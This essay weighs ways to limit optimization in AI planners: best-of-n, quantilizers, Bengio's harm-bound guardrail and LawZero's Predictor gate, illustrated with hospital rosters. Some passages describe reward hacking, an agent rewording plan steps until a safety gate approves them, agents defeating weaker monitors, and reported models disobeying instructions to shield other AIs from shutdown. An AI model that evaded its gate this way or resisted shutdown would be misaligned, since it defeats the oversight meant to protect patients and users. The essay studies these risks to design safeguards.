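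Best-of-n can still deteriorate when n is too large, so a proposed variant picks at random from the top n/M of the n answers. This variant is the quantilizer with q = 1/M, but it is derived differently, as the exact solution to an optimization problem with a penalty for making answers more than M times as likely. The part of the variant's bound that reflects proxy error grows with M but not with n.

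Sriraman and Block say this "provably eliminates reward-hacking", but the claim only means that a larger n can't make the guarantee worse. If M is 1,000 in the rare-exploit example, the system returns an exploit every time, so a developer still has to tune M. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when protection at large n isn't needed, and they say the variant may be too conservative in practice. Their results are purely theoretical.

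A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are, which matters for safety. Suppose an assistant writes letters for tenants. In 99 cases out of 100, its letter is better than 95% of ordinary ones, and in the other case its letter gets the tenant evicted. Its win rate is about 94%. The win rate would be the same if the letter that led to the eviction had been harmless and only slightly worse than every ordinary one.

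### Bengio's harm bound

Bengio and colleagues apply a similar principle to harm in their Scientist AI guardrail, which uses the more cautious interpretation when people's intentions are unclear. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a mathematical bound on the probability of harm, and such a guardrail could use this bound.

The system keeps a collection of theories, each of which explains the data so far and gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A theory can cover the meaning of a rule as well as the facts. If someone tells the kitchen robot to keep hot pans away from people, "away" may mean half a metre in one theory and two metres in another. Each theory has a *posterior*, the probability that it is the true one given its initial plausibility (its *prior*) and how well it has predicted the data.

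The system ranks the theories by posterior. It consults a theory only if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if any consulted theory gives a probability of harm above a chosen threshold. Suppose the robot considers a quick movement past a person, with α = 0.05 and a threshold of 5%:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Consulted? |
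|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2% | Yes |
| C | 0.08 | 20% | Yes |
| D | 0.02 | 90% | No |

The average probability of harm over all four theories is 3.5%, so a guardrail based on the average would allow the movement. The cautious guardrail blocks it because of theory C. The agent can't overcome this block by finding that theories A and B strongly favour the plan.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate among the consulted theories is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time. This guarantee holds even if the agent's own behaviour changes the data it collects. It requires that the true theory is in the collection and that α is less than δ times the true theory's prior. If the prior is one in a million and δ is 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million, so the system must consult some extremely implausible theories.

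When the data are independent draws from an unchanging source, the paper gives a simpler rule: the system uses only the theory whose posterior times its harm probability is highest, which is D in the table. After enough data, that theory's estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability, though the paper doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Unusually, extra computation makes the guardrail stricter, because it allows a more thorough search for plausible theories that predict harm. This fits Bengio's demand that risk fall as computing power grows, as long as the agent's search for plans doesn't outpace the guardrail's search for theories.

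### Errors that nobody is uncertain about

An error that every model shares produces no uncertainty, and Coste's ensembles also have this weakness. If ordinary letters often cite statutes, Yu's predictor rates a letter with an invented statute as familiar. And if none of the robot's theories includes the fact that hot pans scorch wood, none predicts harm to the counter.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on an online forum, raises this point against the harm bound. If the true theory isn't in the collection, the bound provides no guarantee, not even a weaker one. The critique adds that checking whether the collection contains the true theory amounts to checking whether the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which the bound was supposed to help with.

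The critique is right about verification, but designers have an easier task than it implies. They only have to include the true theory among many, not identify it, and including more theories improves their chances. However, adding theories also makes the system more cautious. The prior of each theory usually falls, so α has to fall too, and the system consults more theories that assign low scores to harmless actions.

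### Searching against the uncertainty estimate

A system that maximizes score minus uncertainty favors outputs with high scores and low estimated uncertainty. These include exploits that the proxy overrates and the uncertainty estimate misses. Suppose the estimate catches 99% of the exploits in the earlier example without penalizing any honest letter. One letter in 100,000 is then an undetected exploit, and the best number of candidates rises about tenfold, from about 31 to about 316. At 100,000 candidates, the assistant still has a 63% chance of returning an exploit.

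Yu's results are weak evidence of this. When the researchers selected by the penalty alone, accuracy at 512 candidates was one to two points below its peak on every benchmark, although some of that gap may be noise. Bengio and colleagues list the problem as unsolved for their guardrail. They plan to estimate the bound with neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and ask how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

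The algorithm from Huang and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate each answer's uncertainty. It limits selection by design, but as a result it treats a brilliant letter and a fraudulent one alike.

### The cost of too much caution

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small game in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action has known features, but the agent must learn which features bring reward. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the game "explodes" and ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. They call such tests toy settings and chose them because a program can calculate every posterior exactly.

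Over 10,000 games, the guardrail with a small α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average harm estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game therefore gives no clear evidence that relying on the most cautious plausible theory works better than averaging, at least when the calculations are exact.

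The threshold matters as well. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory let the agent die often when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Twenty-five actions in a row, each with a 10% chance of harm, would have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

More data doesn't always reduce excessive caution, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour as evidence against such theories, but they have no bound on how much caution would remain. In their game, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action. In other settings, doing nothing can itself cause harm, as when a kitchen robot leaves hot oil on the burner.

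## Whether bounded search is a workable position between LeCun and Bengio

A developer can combine caps, quantilizing and pessimism into a planner that searches explicitly, as LeCun wants, but never harder than some fixed limit. This is *bounded search*. It is a workable middle position only if six premises hold:

1. Harm from an imperfect objective grows with optimization strength.
2. Designers can bound that strength at inference.
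3. Search within the bound remains useful enough.
4. The bound survives many steps, repeated use and retraining.
5. The base distribution is safe enough.
6. Developers will keep to the bound.

Each premise holds for some planners and tasks and fails for others.

### Whether harm grows with strength, and whether designers can limit it

The first premise does not hold in general, because with some proxies the true reward keeps improving however hard a system searches. LeCun could reply that the same would be true of a planner with good guardrails.

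The argument needs only a weaker premise. If a search makes every output at most 20 times as likely, its expected harm is at most 20 times that of an unselected output. An unlimited search has no such ceiling. The possible harm therefore grows with the strength of the search, even where the actual harm stays flat. A bound protects against that possible harm, so it is worth having when nobody knows how the proxy behaves among its highest-scoring outputs.

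Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* casts doubt on the second premise by tracing a model's goals to its training. In his account, the model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for achieving goals. He writes that such a system approximately searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and that it searches better when the model is larger and trained for longer.

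Nobody can count the candidates in a search that happens inside a network. A cap of ten drafts would not limit that search, because even the first draft may be the product of a strong search. Bengio doesn't discuss caps in the post, but this inference follows quite directly from his account.

In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as reward hacking, since it isn't clear what the model gains. He thinks imitation of people is a likelier cause, and if so, the behaviour is in the base distribution before any selection.

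The second premise is more likely to hold for LeCun's design. The designers write the cost terms, the world model only predicts, and the search runs in a component that engineers can measure and stop. But a critic that learns long-run costs, or a policy that learns to imitate the planner, moves part of the search into a network. For a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning, a cap on search limits only the optimization that the explicit search adds.

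### What a weaker planner loses

LeCun, who wants planners to search more, would probably object that bounding the search removes much of the reason to build a planner. This too is an inference from his position.

The objection is weak where the gains from search flatten early, but much stronger for hard tasks. If one plan in a million works, a search through 100 plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one that works, while a search through ten million almost always succeeds.

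Designers can set the search limit according to how reliable the verifier is, with no cap for a program that writes proofs and an early stop for one that writes letters. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover tasks that need a strong search and have no trustworthy score. Designing a new drug or running a company may be such tasks, and bounded search may fail to find a good plan for them.

LeCun would probably also object that guardrails make a separate limit on search unnecessary. He has said that future systems will assess safety constraints before they act. If every plan has to satisfy the guardrails, in his view a stronger search should find a better plan among the safe ones.

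### Whether a guardrail is a constraint or another proxy

A planner that schedules nurses on hospital wards might have a cost function that counts wages, agency nurses and uncovered shifts, but not fatigue, because its designers forgot it. Suppose that after complaints they add a hard constraint that nobody may work more than three nights in a row. The planner can check this rule on the roster itself, without predicting anything, so it will never return a roster that breaks the rule.

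A strong search for the cheapest roster may then give a nurse a repeating pattern of three nights on and one night off. That comes to 21 nights in four weeks, or 42 hours a week at eight hours a night, which may not look alarming on a payroll. The rule is a hard constraint on rosters, but it is still a proxy for rest, and the planner has scheduled as many nights as the rule allows.

Such a rule is still more robust than a guardrail cost, which a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh, or a constraint on predicted outcomes, which an error in the world model can defeat. It can fail only in cases its wording doesn't cover. The configurator module in LeCun's architecture adjusts cost terms for each task, so engineers would also have to prevent it from changing the guardrails.

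LeCun's case is strongest for rules that a program can check directly on the plan. Such rules exclude whole classes of bad plans, however hard the planner searches. They don't remove the optimization pressure on whatever they omit, so they complement a bound on search but don't replace it.

### Many steps, many copies and later versions

Simple limits on search still let optimization accumulate when a system runs many times, selects at each step or trains on the outputs it selected. Bengio and colleagues point out a similar problem with the gate they propose in their 2026 paper on the disinterested Predictor. The gate withholds an output if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a threshold α or more. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Many outputs that each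 pass this test could together have a large effect.

Suppose a harm starts with a probability of one in a million and α is 0.1. The system releases 100 outputs, and each raises the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by about 10, and the probability of harm rises to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, but they leave the choice of method to future work.

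Running many copies of an agent causes the same problem. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of AI agents had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, in July. Capping each agent's search does little to limit how much such a group can search. If 1,000 agents each compare ten options and share their results, the group has compared 10,000.

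Retraining is even harder to bound, because a limit on today's planner does not constrain a successor that it helped to build. According to Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio's most immediate request to AI companies is that they not use untrusted AI systems to design the next generation.

The reply is to track the total selection across every step and every copy, measured as drift from the original model. A hospital with one scheduling program could do this, but it would be much harder for a company that serves millions of users and trains new models on the results. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for narrow systems and doubtful for general-purpose agents.

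### The base distribution and rare catastrophes

Limiting a system to outputs close to its ordinary ones makes it safe only to the extent that the ordinary outputs are safe. A hospital could use its own past rosters, whose accident record is known, as the base distribution. But Bengio thinks the ordinary behaviour of a general-purpose model already includes drives that nobody asked for.

He also told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. So he would probably object to quantilizing, since a guarantee that expected harm is at most ten times the base rate is little comfort if nobody knows the base rate and a single failure would be final.

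Yet LawZero's own guarantee has a similar form. Bengio and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of randomly initialized Predictors that are dangerous within any narrow range of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. A quantilizer's bound is also a base rate multiplied by a factor, but its designer chooses the factor.

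Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that take many coordinated errors, because a random network would practically never make them all. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. Bengio too relies on limited selection from a starting point he considers safe, so his objection to a quantilizer would mostly be about which base distribution to trust.

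The fifth premise is reasonable for tasks where there is a long record of people doing them and accidents are tolerable. It has little support when a system does things people have never done, because there is no record to start from.

### Whether developers will keep to the bound

An operator can raise a cap on search by changing a setting, and may get better results the same day. Bengio described the pressure to do so in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he said competition leads companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid. He called this "locally rational" because a company that held back a dangerous model might fall out of the race and become irrelevant.

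Searching through thousands of candidates for every request is expensive, so developers have a commercial incentive to stop early when the gains flatten. But that incentive shrinks as computation gets cheaper, and it is weakest for the valuable, difficult tasks where a strong search is worth the money.

Outside rules could help. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on a standards body, and that Bengio wants treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons. An auditor could more easily count the candidates a planner considers than establish that a network has no hidden goals, but the count would miss any search inside the network. The sixth premise currently depends on incentives and promises, and it is probably the weakest of the six.

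Bengio's alternative also needs time and money. The governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million in September 2026, but a full-scale Scientist AI would need billions, according to Wiblin's summary. In the meantime, Bengio wants to use early versions of the Predictor as guardrails on existing agents. Developers can already limit how much those agents search, so the two measures could work together.

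### A search that a predictor must approve

In LawZero's 2026 design, a Predictor without goals already gates the code that takes actions. Bengio went further in the 80,000 Hours interview and said one can build an agent from an honest Predictor's answers about how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

An agent that ranks actions by the Predictor's answers is searching for the highest score. It would resemble LeCun's planner, with the Predictor as both world model and guardrail. This resemblance is an inference, but it puts the two men much closer together than their public positions suggest. Bengio has said he earlier put too much emphasis on the non-agentic side of his proposal.

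The hybrid is safe only if the Predictor's estimates stay accurate when a planner searches against them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that serious harm would require coordinated, sustained dishonesty across many answers. In its example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users requires 100 wrong approvals per user. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration.

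A search can supply the coordination that the Predictor lacks, because it can collect the errors a harmful plan needs even when they are scattered. Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps, and the gate has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each wording of each step. If the agent submits the plan once, in one wording, the chance that every step is approved is 10⁻²⁰⁰. But if the agent can reword each step until the gate approves it, it needs about 100 attempts per step, or 10,000 in all.

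Bengio and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem, which covers only dangers that arise in the Predictor itself. They list adversarial queries and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor as outside its scope. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so it would treat the hundredth rewording like the first unless the surrounding code included the earlier attempts in the query, which the design allows.

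In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio accepted that a clever agent trained separately from the guardrail might find proposals that the guardrail misjudges, especially if the agent had data on past refusals. He called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect.

He gave two answers. First, the Predictor would estimate how reliable its own answer was, and the system would reject any proposal on which the answer was unreliable. This stops errors that the Predictor rates as unreliable, but a strong search can still find errors that it rates as reliable. Second, LawZero would train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that training never pushes the agent into areas where the guardrail is uncertain. This goes further because it changes what the agent learns to propose, but it isn't available for a guardrail on another company's agent, which is the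 use that Bengio expects first.

How hard the search presses on the gate depends on what happens after a refusal:

- If the planner submits the best of n drafts once and a refusal ends the matter, any plan that the gate wrongly approves is at most n times as likely as in the base distribution.
- If the planner writes n new drafts after each refusal, the limit rises to n/w, where w is the share of submissions that the gate approves. With 20 drafts and one approval in ten, a wrongly approved plan can become 200 times as likely.
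- If the planner learns from the refusals, neither limit holds, because the base distribution itself shifts toward plans that the gate approves.

Bounding search therefore protects the gate, as long as the bound applies to the total number of drafts across resubmissions and nobody trains the planner on the gate's decisions.

The hybrid also puts optimization pressure on the definition of harm, which people have to specify. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to "stand up to optimization pressure" would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They say theirs needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis and never trains the Predictor. That is a good reply for the Predictor alone, but in the hybrid the planner's plans have to pass the guardrail, so a gap in the definition matters again.

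Bengio has given different accounts of how capable the guardrail must be. When he launched LawZero, he said that it should be "at least as smart" as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In the 2026 interview, he said that a guardrail needs less computation because it specializes in predicting harm, but also that an agent could defeat a less intelligent monitor. These statements are consistent only if a specialist can match the agent at judging harm while using less computation. Limiting the agent's search would make that easier.

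### A hospital roster under each limit

The hospital planner draws monthly rosters from a model of the hospital's past ones. Suppose that, before anyone added the rule about nights, one in 2,000 of the rosters it drew was dangerous, giving a nurse so many nights that a serious medication error became likely. Such a roster needed no agency staff, so it cost less than every safe one. The hospital has 50 wards and uses 600 rosters a year.

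In the last two rows of the table, the planner uses the cheapest roster that a predictor approves. The predictor approves every safe roster and wrongly approves 2% of the dangerous ones:

| Method | Chance that a roster is dangerous | Dangerous rosters per year |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.05% | 0.3 |
| Cheapest of 100,000 | nearly 100% | 600 |
| Cheapest of 20 | 1% | 6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.5% | 3 |
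| Cheapest approved of 100,000 | 63% | 379 |
| Cheapest approved of 20 | 0.02% | 0.12 |

The cap on candidates prevents 99% of the dangerous rosters that the large search would produce, but it still leaves six a year, 20 times as many as with no selection. The quantilizer produces half as many, and its rosters rank about as well on cost. The predictor alone does poorly against the large search, but together with the cap it reduces dangerous rosters to about one every eight years, fewer than with no selection.

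A cap on search depth helps very little. A shift planner that looks three days ahead can still give one worker ten night shifts in a row, adding them one at a time, if each extra night scores best under its objective. This can happen even if its predictions are perfectly accurate, because the error is in the objective.

A short planning horizon makes the problem worse. Exhausted nurses call in sick or resign, and replacing them costs money. If its world model has learned this pattern, a planner that counts a year of costs would avoid many exhausting rosters, even though no cost term measures fatigue. A planner that counts only this month's costs has no incentive to avoid them. Even the planner with the longer horizon would ignore harm to patients that never appears in the hospital's accounts. Approval by an overseer, as in MONA, would do better if a ward manager looked at each assignment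 and noticed the tenth night.

A satisficer accepts the first roster within budget. If a tenth of ordinary rosters meet the budget, the satisficer does as well as the quantilizer. But suppose influenza keeps many nurses at home and the budget stays the same. If only one roster in 2,000 is now both safe and within budget, half the rosters the satisficer accepts will be dangerous. It would be safer for the program to report that the budget can't be met.

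Pessimism about cost does not help here, because five cost models trained on the payroll would all correctly rate the exhausting roster as cheap. Pessimism about harm is more promising. It is common knowledge that tired nurses make mistakes, so a guardrail of Bengio's kind would probably include a theory that predicts harm. The guardrail works only if someone asks it about harm to patients and staff. If it rejects a roster, the ward also needs a safe fallback, such as a roster written by the ward manager, because having no roster is dangerous too.

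None of the limits on selection helps with harms that are already common. Suppose that in 20% of past rosters someone works a late shift and then an early one the next morning, and that these rosters cost less than the rest. The cheapest of 20 rosters will contain such a turnaround about 99% of the time, and the quantilizer's roster will always contain one. The designers have to add fatigue to the objective or forbid these turnarounds.

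A hospital is a favourable case for bounded search, because nurses complain and managers can change the next roster. With a cap of 20, most wards would get safe rosters while the designers found out what they had forgotten. The designers would not have this chance to correct an error that nobody could see or reverse.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
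| Cap on candidates | How much more likely selection can make any output | A rough idea of how common exploits are | Many uses, selection at every step, training on winners |
| Cap on search depth | The steps over which prediction errors build up | An estimate of how far ahead the world model is reliable | A flawed objective, or a critic that adds long-run value |
| Short planning horizon | The gain from schemes that pay off later | Steps that an overseer can judge | Exploits in one step, and warning signs that come late |
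| Satisficing | The reward for extreme scores | A threshold that many honest outputs can meet | Tasks where few honest outputs pass |
| Quantilizing | Expected harm, as a multiple of the base rate | A safe base distribution over whole plans | Common harms, harms that combine, very many uses |
| Pessimism | Reliance on doubtful scores | Uncertainty estimates that survive the search | Errors that every model shares |
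| Hard guardrail | Plans that violate a written rule | A rule that a program can check on the plan itself | Gaps in the wording, or false predictions if the rule concerns outcomes |
| Approval by a predictor | Actions with high predicted harm | An honest predictor, a good definition of harm and a safe fallback | Unlimited resubmission, or a planner that learns from refusals |
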